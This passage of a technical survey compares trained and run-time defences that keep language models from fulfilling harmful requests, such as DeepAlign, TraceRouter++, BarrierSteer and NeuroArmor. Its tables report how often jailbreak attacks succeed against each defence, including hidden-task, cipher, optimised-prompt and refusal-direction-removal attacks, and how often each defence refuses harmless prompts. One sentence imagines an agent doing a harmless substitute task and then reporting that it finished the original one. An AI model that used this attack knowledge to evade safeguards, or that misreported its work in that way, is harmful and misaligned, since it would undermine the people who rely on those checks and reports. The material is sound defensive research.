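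The target is the safe state minus the harmful state, not the safe state itself. In the running example, the harmful state is (7,3) and its matched safe state is (1.5,2.8), so the target is (−5.5,−0.2). The loss is lowest for any state that points in this direction from the origin, whatever its length.

| New state | Cosine with the difference |
|---|---|
| (7,3), unchanged | −0.93 |
| (1.5,2.8), the matched safe state | −0.50 |
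| (−5.5,−0.2) | 1 |
| (−55,−2) | 1 |

Moving to the safe state improves the score, but training would push the state well past it. DeepAlign therefore combines replacing the harmful state with removing it. The harmless answer determines the direction, and subtracting the harmful state also pushes the new state away from the old one. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the resulting direction may not correspond to any meaningful state. They think this may be why about 0.5% of the model's responses contained nonsense.

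They suggest subtracting only part of the harmful state, but have not tested this. Subtracting a fifth of it would make the target in the example (0.1, 2.2), which has a cosine similarity of 0.90 with the safe state.

### DeepAlign's results

Zhang and colleagues tested DeepAlign on Llama-3-8B and Llama-2-7B with 520 harmful requests and six attacks. The table gives the Llama-3 results as percentages, and its last three rows measure competence. AlpacaEval's win rate is the share of ordinary prompts on which a judge model prefers the tested model's answer over one from a version of GPT-4.

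| Test | Original | Circuit breakers | DeepAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests fulfilled | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Request hidden in a programming task | 89.8 | 45.2 | 0 |
| Request disguised and then reassembled | 93.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Request and answer in code or cipher | 16.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Automatically searched string added | 30.2 | 1.7 | 0.8 |
| Long prompt optimised against the model | 94.6 | 81.0 | 6.0 |
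| Hidden states edited to prevent refusal | 66.9 | 59.2 | 7.9 |
| AlpacaEval win rate | 30.1 | 29.9 | 29.6 |
| Harmless OR-Bench prompts refused | 11.9 | 53.7 | 10.1 |
| Hardest OR-Bench prompts refused | 84.5 | 99.2 | 81.5 |

DeepAlign defended at least as well as circuit breakers against every attack, and far better against three. It also refused slightly fewer harmless requests than the original model, whereas Goyal and Daumé found that reducing over-refusal usually weakened the defence against disguised requests. In Llama-2, DeepAlign lowered OR-Bench refusals from 17.1% to 14.4%, while circuit breakers raised them to 31.1%. Some of the circuit breakers' refusals may have been gibberish, which the grader counted as refusing.

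The competence tests were narrow and could have missed a loss like RepBend's on GSM8K. Both models are small. The hardest attacks took so much computing time that Zhang and colleagues ran some tests on only 100 requests. In those tests, they also aimed the optimised-prompt attack at the layers DeepAlign had retrained, and it succeeded at most 7% of the time.

### Relevant answers compared with refusals

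Zhang and colleagues retrained Llama-3 with three other versions of the target, keeping everything else the same, to find out which part of the target mattered. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

| Target | Programming task | Hidden states edited | Optimised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant harmless answer minus harmful state | 0 | 7.9 | 2 |
| Relevant harmless answer only | 53.5 | 8.8 | 92 |
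| Away from the harmful state only | 13.3 | 72.1 | 80 |
| Refusal minus harmful state | 0 | 63.1 | 76 |

The first and last rows compare a matched target with a generic refusal under the same loss. Both targets stopped the programming attack, but the refusal target did much worse against the other two attacks. Zhang and colleagues argue that training on refusals concentrates safety in a single direction, which an attacker can remove, whereas relevant answers vary with the request, so no single direction controls them.

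However, with only the matched harmless answer as the target, the optimised prompt succeeded 92% of the time. The cosine loss may be responsible. In the running example, the harmful state at (7,3) already has a cosine of 0.78 with the safe state at (1.5,2.8). If real states share a large common component, this loss is nearly satisfied before training starts. Subtracting the harmful state removes the common component and gives training something to change. The result therefore shows a weakness of combining a safe target with a cosine loss, and a loss based on ordinary distance might not share it.

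Training on relevant harmless answers helped even without a loss on hidden states. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned two versions of Llama-3 on text alone, one to refuse harmful requests and the other to give relevant harmless answers to them. The programming attack succeeded 88% of the time against the first version and 64% against the second, and an attack that edits the hidden states succeeded 15% and 8% of the time. The programming attack was still far more effective against the second version than against the full method.

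Zhang and colleagues did not measure over-refusal for these alternatives, so it is unclear how much of DeepAlign's low refusal rate comes from the matched answers. When they removed the retain loss, every attack failed, but the model also failed to answer ordinary prompts, and its win rate on AlpacaEval fell to zero.

### Six defences under one setup

Each of these papers tests its own method against older ones, using its own attacks and judges. In September 2026, *Decoy Direction Optimization* (Muhamed, Diab and Smith, 2026) compared six trained defences on Llama-3-8B under the same setup, but did not include DeepAlign. The paper also introduces a seventh defence, which plants a false signal to mislead anyone trying to locate the refusal direction.

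Two of the six methods, LAT and ReFAT, train a model to stay safe when its hidden states are disturbed. In the table, MT-Bench scores are out of 10 and all other values are percentages. The last two columns show how often the model fulfilled harmful requests after its refusal direction was projected out, and after an automated tool edited refusal out of its weights.

| Defence | MMLU | MT-Bench | Harmless XSTest prompts answered | Plain harmful requests | Direction removed | Weights edited |
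|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.1 | 7.89 | 94.8 | 3.8 | 85.1 | 88.7 |
| Circuit breakers | 67.6 | 7.73 | 95.6 | 11.3 | 1.1 | 24.0 |
| RepBend | 64.4 | 7.69 | 98.4 | 0.0 | 4.8 | 1.3 |
| Triplet | 67.7 | 7.78 | 98.0 | 0.0 | 18.1 | 0.0 |
| Triplet, harder examples | 65.6 | 7.47 | 96.8 | 25.6 | 7.7 | 30.0 |
| LAT | 67.8 | 7.52 | 20.8 | 0.0 | 6.8 | 82.3 |
| ReFAT | 67.2 | 7.37 | 60.4 | 0.0 | 4.4 | 85.3 |

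The plain triplet method had the best MT-Bench score of the six and kept nearly all of the model's knowledge, but it was the weakest when someone removed the refusal direction. Its zero in the last column overstates its resistance, because the edited model's text had deteriorated. RepBend resisted both edits well but lost nearly four points on MMLU.

Circuit breakers, RepBend and the triplet versions all answered at least 95% of the harmless prompts, far more than LAT and ReFAT did. The result for circuit breakers is weak evidence because their retain set included XSTest prompts.

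The triplet version trained on harder examples did best against embedding attacks in the earlier study, but here it fulfilled a quarter of plain harmful requests, compared with 3.8% for the undefended model. Circuit breakers also made the model less safe on this test. Training may have moved the request states that normally lead to a refusal, so that the model started to answer requests it would once have declined. Or the judges may have counted requests as fulfilled when the answers began compliantly and then broke down. Muhamed and colleagues averaged three judges, including the HarmBench judge that Simko and colleagues had found prone to this mistake.

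They tested four of the defences, none of them a triplet version, on five more model families. The table compares circuit breakers with RepBend, again by the percentage of harmful requests the models fulfilled.

| Model | Direction removed: no defence | Circuit breakers | RepBend | Plain requests: no defence | Circuit breakers | RepBend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-1.5-9B | 84.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 27.0 | 50.3 | 44.3 |
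| Qwen3-8B | 90.7 | 77.6 | 24.8 | 8.5 | 10.7 | 0.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 66.5 | 65.0 | 5.5 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 86.3 | 35.2 | 81.0 | 40.6 | 0.0 | 18.9 |
| GLM-4-9B | 87.0 | 6.5 | 13.3 | 26.1 | 8.5 | 0.0 |

The ranking changes from model to model. RepBend was much better in Qwen3 and Gemma, and circuit breakers were better in Mistral and GLM. In Yi, both defences blocked every request after the refusal direction was removed, but both made the model more willing to fulfil plain harmful requests. MT-Bench scores stayed within 0.2 points of the original in all five families, in contrast to the collapse that Chua and colleagues saw when they applied RepBend to Qwen-2.5. Muhamed and colleagues tried only three to five settings for each defence in each model, so better tuning might change some of the figures. Still, a good result for one of these losses in Llama-3 is weak evidence of how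 it will do in other models.

### What a matched answer costs

A matched target depends on the model that writes the harmless version. Zhang and colleagues asked this rewriter to stay close to the original wording, which makes the pairs more alike but also makes harmful content more likely to remain. Only WildGuard checks for such content, and if it misses a harmful answer, training steers the target model toward that answer. WildGuard also doesn't test whether the rewritten request is still relevant. When a request has no close harmless counterpart, the rewriter may produce something that shares only a few words with the original.

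Zhang and colleagues recommend that each model write its own harmless answers, because a model learns more easily from text in its own style. Each new model therefore needs new answers, but the rewritten requests can be reused.

The larger problem is that the model may answer a question the user didn't ask. This does no harm in the rent example, because the user will notice that the note is polite. Other substitutions are harder to spot. Someone who asks how to hide income from the tax office might get a list of legal deductions and conclude that these would cover the hidden income too. An agent might carry out a harmless version of a task and report that it has finished the original one.

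A harm classifier would score all these answers as safe. The OR-Bench grader may catch some of them, because it is instructed to count an answer that merely suggests an alternative as a refusal. But it is also instructed to accept any direct attempt at an answer, however inaccurate or irrelevant, so a subtle substitution could pass. Zhang and colleagues read 100 direct answers from each model on each version of OR-Bench and found no nonsense, but they did not report checking whether the answers matched the questions.

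A developer could have the harmless answers begin by explaining that the model has changed the request. This would be more honest, but it would also give the answers a common opening, as refusals have. If DeepAlign is hard to disable because its answers vary, the explanation might weaken the defence.

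## Defences that use a safe reference while the model runs

RepBend, the triplet loss and DeepAlign build their targets into a model's weights. A developer can instead leave the weights unchanged and correct the hidden states each time the model runs. Three defences from 2026 do this with a safe reference. TraceRouter++ maps selected values onto those the model has on safe inputs, BarrierSteer learns a safe region, and NeuroArmor compares each prompt with safe versions of the same prompt.

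A defence that uses a safe reference can outperform plain removal because its target may be better, or because it may act only when it detects harm and so leave harmless states unchanged. If a method combines a safe target with a detector, all of its advantage could come from the detector.

### Tracing harmful content through the layers

In *TraceRouter* (January 2026), Shi, Li and colleagues argue that harmful content travels through a model along a path of neurons in many layers, so blocking a few neurons in one place lets it pass elsewhere. They use a sparse autoencoder to find where the path starts.

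A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a hidden state in terms of a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once:

z = TopK(W_enc h), h ≈ W_dec z

The first matrix gives each feature a score, and TopK keeps the largest scores and sets the rest to zero. The second matrix rebuilds the state from the features that remain. Training makes the rebuilt state as close to the original as possible. Shi and colleagues use four times as many features as the state has numbers, for example 3,072 features for a state of 768 numbers.

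Suppose one feature has the vector (3,1) and responds to violence, while another has the vector (1,1) and responds to cooking. The state (7,3) equals 2 × (3,1) + 1 × (1,1), so it contains two units of the violence feature and one of the cooking feature. Training doesn't label the features, so researchers must infer what each one means from the inputs that activate it, and some have no clear meaning.

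TraceRouter finds the path in three steps:

1. It looks for the layer where harmful content first stands out. For pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, it measures the attention between a sensitive modifier and the noun it describes, then subtracts the change in attention at unrelated words. The first layer where this score peaks is the starting layer.
2. It trains a sparse autoencoder on that layer and keeps the features that are active more often and more strongly on harmful prompts than on harmless ones.
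3. It finds the neurons to which these features contribute most, sets them to zero, and runs the model again. The neurons in later layers that are usually active and change most form the rest of the path.

The autoencoder only helps to find the path. The edit itself acts on ordinary neurons and multiplies each value a on the path by the same factor:

a' = (1 − λ)a

At λ = 1, this deletes the value. For the image generator Stable Diffusion, Shi and colleagues chose λ = 2, which reverses the value's sign (8 becomes −8), like the reflection in the section on LEACE.

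### From suppression to transport

In November 2026, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TraceRouter++*, kept the search for the path and replaced the edit. They record each path neuron's values on unsafe inputs and on a set of benign prompts. They then send every value to the safe value of the same rank:

T(a) = F_safe⁻¹(F_unsafe(a))

F_unsafe(a) is the share of unsafe values at or below a, and F_safe⁻¹ gives the safe value at that share. This mapping is one-dimensional optimal transport, as in Linear-AcT, except that it matches the ranked values exactly instead of fitting a straight line through them.

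Suppose a neuron takes the values 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 on unsafe inputs, and 0, 1, 1.5, 2 and 5 on safe ones. A value of 8 is the fourth-lowest of the five unsafe values, so it maps to the fourth-lowest safe value, 2. The table compares this with other edits to the same neuron.

| Edit | 8 becomes | A safe value of 5 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Delete (λ = 1) | 0 | 0 |
| Reverse (λ = 2) | −8 | −5 |
| Shift by the difference in averages | 3.9 | 0.9 |
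| TraceRouter++ | 2 | 1 |

The last column matters because TraceRouter++ has no detector and edits every input. It changes the safe value of 5 considerably, but the result is still a value the neuron takes on safe inputs, so the choice of target limits how much the edit damages harmless text.

Like Linear-AcT, the method treats each neuron separately. Shi and colleagues found that after the edit, the remaining mismatch with the safe values was 0.1% for individual neurons but 33% for how the neurons vary together.

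### What transport added

The later paper reruns the old method alongside the new one. All figures in the table are percentages except the CLIP score, which measures how well images match their prompts.

| Test | No edit | TraceRouter | TraceRouter++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks blocked, Llama-3-8B | 63.2 | 99.2 | 99.5 |
| Attacks blocked, Mistral-7B | 6.6 | 97.8 | 98.8 |
| Knowledge questions, Llama-3-8B | 71.5 | 70.7 | 71.1 |
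| Knowledge questions, Mistral-7B | 63.0 | 61.8 | 62.4 |
| Harmless prompts refused, Llama-3-8B | 3.2 | 3.6 | 3.5 |
| Harmless prompts refused, Mistral-7B | 1.2 | 2.8 | 2.3 |
| Violence avoided, Stable Diffusion | 59.9 | 93.2 | 96.1 |
| Adversarial prompts blocked, Stable Diffusion | 1.3 | 73.5 | 76.0 |
| CLIP score, Stable Diffusion | 31.34 | 30.75 | 31.08 |

Transport did better in every row, but most of the differences were small enough that variation between runs could explain them. On the same attacks, circuit breakers blocked 97.4% in Llama and 90.6% in Mistral, while LEACE blocked only 69.0% in Llama and 21.2% in Mistral.

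Even this small advantage depends on which TraceRouter results we use for comparison. In the first paper, Shi and colleagues reported that TraceRouter blocked 99.6% of attacks in Llama and 98.8% in Mistral, with a CLIP score of 31.27. Compared with those figures, safety in the language models was almost the same with transport, and the CLIP score was lower.

The tests evidently changed between the papers, since the unedited model MiniGPT-4 scored 23.8 on a test of image understanding in the first paper and 16.0 in the second. The method also changed slightly beyond the edit itself. Both versions search for the path in the same way, but for the transport version the team retuned the size of the autoencoder and added a set of safe prompts that the old version didn't need.

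A second experiment kept the path fixed and compared three edits. LLaVA is a language model that also accepts images as input. FID measures how much each edit changes ordinary pictures, so lower is better.

| Edit to the same path | Llama-3: attacks blocked | Knowledge | LLaVA: attacks blocked | Image understanding | Stable Diffusion: nudity avoided | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 71.5 | 49.0 | 47.5 | 82.2 | – |
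| Suppression | 74.2 | 71.4 | 77.4 | 47.8 | 96.3 | 19.12 |
| Linear steering | 97.4 | 70.5 | 95.7 | 45.6 | 72.2 | 16.24 |
| Transport | 99.5 | 71.1 | 99.4 | 47.4 | 99.3 | 8.62 |

These results seem to favour the safe target, but linear steering may also use one. The method Shi and colleagues cite for linear steering adds a difference in means, so if they used it in the usual way, it also moves states toward a safe average. In the two language models, a rough safe target would then account for most of the gain, and exact matching for the last few points. In the image generator, linear steering made the model less safe than no edit at all.

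The results for suppression are harder to accept. Suppression blocked 74.2% of attacks on Llama here, but the old TraceRouter, which also uses suppression, blocked 99.2% in the other table. In a third test, suppressing the path lowered the share to 61.4%, and amplifying it raised the share to 75.8%. For LLaVA, suppression lowered the share to 18.2% and amplification raised it to 78.6%. Differences in strength might explain the gaps, but the later paper does not discuss them.

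Shi and colleagues conclude from the third test that, in language models, the path takes part in recognising harm and so helps the model refuse. This contradicts the original reason for suppressing the path and makes the success of transport puzzling. Transport takes its target values from benign prompts, which give the model no reason to refuse, and Rumbelow's similar replacement made models comply with harmful requests. The puzzle doesn't arise in Stable Diffusion, where suppressing the path reduced nudity and amplifying it increased nudity.

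The best evidence that the targets matter comes from moving the values only part of the way to them, or past them. These percentages are for Llama-3-8B, where a strength of 1 moves the values exactly to their targets.

| Strength | Attacks blocked | Knowledge | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63.2 | 71.5 | 3.2 |
| 0.5 | 82.8 | 71.5 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 99.5 | 71.1 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 99.6 | 70.3 | 7.6 |
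| 3 | 99.9 | 68.5 | 12.4 |

Going past the safe values added almost no safety and reduced competence, so the developers could use those values as the stopping point. However, transport only helped when applied to the right neurons. When the developers applied it to random paths, Llama blocked 62.8% of attacks, about the same as with no edit.

TraceRouter++ edits every input, so none of its benefit can come from detection at run time. But its high scores may not hold against a determined attacker. An attack that searched for strings that worked on the edited model itself succeeded 26.6% of the time in Llama and 47.6% in Mistral. Shi and colleagues did not run this attack on the suppression version, so we don't know whether transport is harder to get around than suppression. The language tests also cover only multiple-choice questions and refusals, and the judges' instructions count any answer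 without usable harmful content, including garbled text, as a successful defence.

### BarrierSteer: a learned boundary

*Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, February 2026) introduced BarrierSteer, which sets a boundary that the model's internal state should not cross, rather than a target for each value as TraceRouter++ does. Activation capping similarly sets a minimum along one direction. BarrierSteer learns its boundaries from examples, and they can be curved.

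The training data consists of a model's answers to harmful requests under nine kinds of attack. A classifier labels each answer as safe or unsafe. Every token's hidden state at layer 20 gets the label of the whole answer, so even a harmless word in an unsafe answer counts as unsafe. This gives about 2.75 million labelled states per model. Tran and colleagues then train four small neural networks, called barriers, that each turn a hidden state h into a score b(h). A safe state should score at least zero on all four, and an unsafe state should score below zero on at least one.

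When the model writes, the method checks the state at each token and leaves it alone if every score is at least zero. Otherwise it makes the smallest change that satisfies a rule from control theory, the mathematics of keeping machines such as robots within safe limits. For a single barrier, the rule is

g·(h' − h_prev) + αb(h) ≥ 0

where h_prev is the state at the previous token, g is the direction in which the safety score rises fastest, and α is the strength. A formula gives h' directly, so the model doesn't have to search for it.

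In the running example, a simple barrier would be b(h) = 4 − h₁, where h₁ is the first coordinate. This puts the boundary halfway between the benign and harmful averages. Suppose the state moves from (3,2) at one token to (7,3) at the next, where its score is −3. With α = 0.1, the rule requires the first coordinate to end up 0.3 below its previous value of 3, so the state becomes (2.7,3). The second coordinate keeps its new value.

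The reference is therefore partly the model's own previous state. If that state was already harmful, such as (6,2), the same rule would move (7,3) only to (5.7,3), which is still on the harmful side. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that one step may not reach the safe region, and that the mathematical guarantees apply to the text only if the barriers capture what makes text harmful.

To combine several barriers, they use a smooth version of the lowest score:

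B(h) = −(1/κ) ln Σ exp(−κb_k(h))

B is never higher than the lowest individual score, so a state that satisfies the combined barrier also satisfies each individual one. The constant κ sets how heavily B weights the worst violation.

### Against directional ablation and circuit breakers

Tran and colleagues compared their method with directional ablation (plain projection) and with circuit breakers, which they trained themselves. The requests covered 80 harmful behaviours that did not appear in training. The table gives percentages. An adaptive attack adjusts its prompts to the defended model.

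| Model and test | No defence | Ablation | Circuit breakers | BarrierSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B: nine attacks succeed | 19.5 | 13.6 | 9.9 | 0.0 |
| Adaptive attack succeeds | 70.0 | 32.0 | 56.0 | 53.0 |
| Harmless prompts refused | 28.0 | 43.2 | 34.5 | 32.0 |
| GSM8K | 74.2 | 49.5 | 73.4 | 73.7 |
| Ministral-8B: nine attacks succeed | 51.2 | 51.8 | 30.2 | 0.8 |
| Adaptive attack succeeds | 74.0 | 80.0 | 66.0 | 19.6 |
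| Harmless prompts refused | 20.4 | 17.2 | 16.3 | 21.0 |
| GSM8K | 64.2 | 64.1 | 64.9 | 62.6 |
| Llama-2-7B: nine attacks succeed | 6.1 | 3.2 | 6.7 | 1.3 |
| Adaptive attack succeeds | 72.0 | 80.0 | 68.0 | 1.6 |
| Harmless prompts refused | 41.6 | 48.8 | 42.4 | 43.4 |
| GSM8K | 20.9 | 19.9 | 20.9 | 20.9 |
| Qwen2-1.5B: nine attacks succeed | 23.9 | 17.0 | 23.9 | 0.7 |
| Adaptive attack succeeds | 62.0 | 60.0 | 49.3 | 24.8 |
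| Harmless prompts refused | 27.6 | 34.8 | 26.5 | 29.4 |
| GSM8K | 24.9 | 13.1 | 26.7 | 13.0 |

BarrierSteer stopped nearly all of the nine familiar attacks and usually reduced the model's competence only slightly. Gemma scored 7.15 on MT-Bench with BarrierSteer, compared with 7.19 unedited, 5.91 with circuit breakers and 4.96 with ablation.

Four things weaken the comparison:

- The barriers had trained on the same nine kinds of attack, though with other requests. The adaptive attack was new to them, and in Gemma it still succeeded 53% of the time, with wide variation between runs.
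- The classifier that labelled the training data also judged the results, so any blind spot in it would go unnoticed.
- The circuit breakers did much worse than in other studies. They gave Llama-2 and Qwen no protection against the nine attacks, which suggests that this training did not work well.
- Qwen lost almost half its score on school mathematics with BarrierSteer. It lost about as much with three other run-time edits, and even with BarrierSteer at a tenth of the strength, so the software that applies the edits may be at fault.

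The results also depend more on the strength, α, than the table suggests. Tran and colleagues write that they used α = 0.01 throughout, but their detailed results show that only the table's Qwen figures match that setting. The figures for the other three models match α = 0.1. At 0.01, the adaptive attack would have succeeded against Ministral 61% of the time instead of 20%. At 0.2, Ministral would have refused 68% of harmless prompts and scored 10% on GSM8K. The defence works well only within a narrow range of strengths, which a developer would have to find for each model.

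### The same detector with different corrections

One small experiment by Tran and colleagues comes closest to separating the effect of the target from that of detection. They kept the trained barriers as a detector in Gemma and changed only what happened when a barrier detected harm. With no defence, 19.5% of attacks succeeded.

| Correction | Applied to every state | Applied only when a barrier detects harm |
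|---|---|---|
| Add the safe average minus the unsafe one | 19.0 | 18.2 |
| Project out that direction | 13.6 | 12.5 |
| BarrierSteer's correction | – | 0.0 |

Adding the detector lowered the success of attacks by about one point, while changing the correction lowered it by 12 to 18 points. Detection alone therefore can't explain how well BarrierSteer resists attacks.

The first row suggests that safe targets don't explain all of the success, though. The method there is ordinary translation with a detector, which has a safe target and changes only states that look harmful, yet it barely worked. BarrierSteer's correction varies in direction and size from one state to the next, but the experiment doesn't show which of these differences matters. Tran and colleagues also tried the fixed vector at only one strength, and they didn't test the simplest use of a detector, which is to stop the answer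 and print a refusal. In Zou and colleagues' tests, a probe used that way did almost as well as circuit breakers.

Detection should help most on harmless text, but the experiment measured only attacks. Applying projection to every state lowered Gemma's GSM8K score by 25 points. Applying it only when a barrier detects harm might have avoided most of that loss.

The tests of strength give some indirect evidence on this. In Qwen, raising the correction strength α from 0.01 to 1 increased refusals of harmless prompts from 29% to 77% and lowered MMLU from 56% to 38%. A stronger correction would not affect harmless prompts if the barriers reacted only to harm, so they must often react to ordinary text as well. BarrierSteer therefore has small side effects at the usual strength partly because the correction is weak.

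Tran and colleagues also trained a separate barrier for each of 14 kinds of harm and combined them in Qwen. The share of harmful answers fell from 22.8% to 0.9%, compared with 4.7% for the average single barrier. Using straight boundaries instead of curved ones gave 2.9%. But this experiment used α = 1, the strength at which the earlier barriers had made Qwen refuse most harmless prompts. Without a measure of over-refusal, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the model refusing harmful and harmless prompts alike.

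BarrierSteer slows generation only slightly. Generating a set of answers with Qwen took 39 seconds with BarrierSteer and 35 without it, while an older method that searches for each corrected state took 102 seconds.

### NeuroArmor: safe versions of the same prompt

*NeuroArmor* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, June 2026) makes a new reference for each prompt, instead of using the same boundary, learned from many texts, for all of them. This reference is similar to a matched target, such as the rewritten requests in DeepAlign, but it is made at run time and without retraining.

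The method works as follows:

1. It writes three safe variants of the prompt. They keep the topic but ask about the risks, about why a model would refuse, or about a lawful alternative. If it has no stored variants for the topic, it fills in fixed templates.
2. It runs the model on the prompt and on the variants, and compares the hidden states at the last token.
3. If the states are consistent, the model answers as usual. If they are not, the method sends the prompt down one of two branches. The refusal branch moves the state toward the safe variants' average or along a general safety direction, so that the model refuses. The recovery branch is for prompts that only look suspicious, and moves the state toward a harmless reading that the model can answer.

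The main sign of a mismatch is the projection gap:

gap = |c(prompt) − average c(variant)|

where c is the component along the safety direction, the average safe state minus the average harmful one. In the running example, this direction is (−1,0). A prompt at (7,3) has a component of −7. If its variants lie at (2,1), (3,2) and (1,3), their components average −2 and the gap is 5. Two further measures compare the angles of the states and how widely they scatter. A simple model that has learned the usual range of all three decides whether the prompt is an outlier, with help from hand-written rules for disguised requests and long conversations.

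Comparing a prompt with its own safe variants accounts for differences between topics. A harmless question about poisons may lie closer to the harmful side than a question about gardening does, and a fixed threshold might flag it. But its safe variants would also be about poisons, so the gap between the question and its variants could still be small.

### Attacks and harmless prompts

Lin and colleagues tested NeuroArmor on 2,416 disguised harmful requests and 2,925 harmless but often sensitive ones. The table gives percentages for Llama-3-8B. "Direct steering" moves states along the safety direction without NeuroArmor's checks and branches. Llama Guard is a separate model that screens text.

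| Defence | Attacks succeed | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.6 | 30.3 |
| Direct steering | 23.9 | 33.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 26.6 | 9.6 |
| NeuroArmor | 1.6 | 22.1 |

NeuroArmor reduced both successful attacks and refusals of harmless prompts. In Gemma-2-9B, it lowered the success rate of attacks from 53.5% to 1.9% and the refusal rate for harmless prompts from 41.4% to 26.5%. The figure for Llama Guard probably counts only the screening model's own decisions, since Llama-3 alone refuses 30% of these prompts.

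An attack counts as successful whenever the defence doesn't block the answer, even if the answer is useless, which probably inflates some of the original rates. Requests written in Base64, which encodes text as letters and digits, succeeded every time against the undefended Llama, but some of the answers may have been harmless because the model could not decode the request. Lin and colleagues also had GPT-4 and people examine the answers that got through, and found that NeuroArmor's were much less likely to be harmful.

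Attacks spread over several turns of conversation were the hardest to defend against. NeuroArmor lowered their success rate from 83.7% to 13.8% in Llama and from 87.7% to 26.2% in Gemma.

The gain on harmless prompts came almost entirely from the hardest OR-Bench prompts, where Llama's refusal rate fell from 65.3% to 47.8%. On 250 safe prompts from XSTest, the rate rose from 3.2% to 4.0%, a difference of two prompts.

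These comparisons can't separate the target's effect on the defence against attacks from the detector's. NeuroArmor differs from direct steering in its detector, its target, its two branches and its rules for special cases. It also rewrites how the assistant continues some conversations. Lin and colleagues report a version that runs the detector and records its decisions but never changes an answer, so it performs like the undefended model. A detector followed by a standard refusal would be a more useful comparison. Lin and colleagues credit the combination of detection and routing, and they don't claim that each kind of edit is necessary.

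The undefended Llama refused 885 of the 2,925 harmless prompts, and with NeuroArmor it refused 645. A detector that only triggers refusals could not lower this number, because it would leave the model's own refusals in place. The 240 fewer refusals must come from the step after detection, which turns suspicious prompts toward a harmless reading. That step is safe only if the method has some way of keeping harmful requests out of it.
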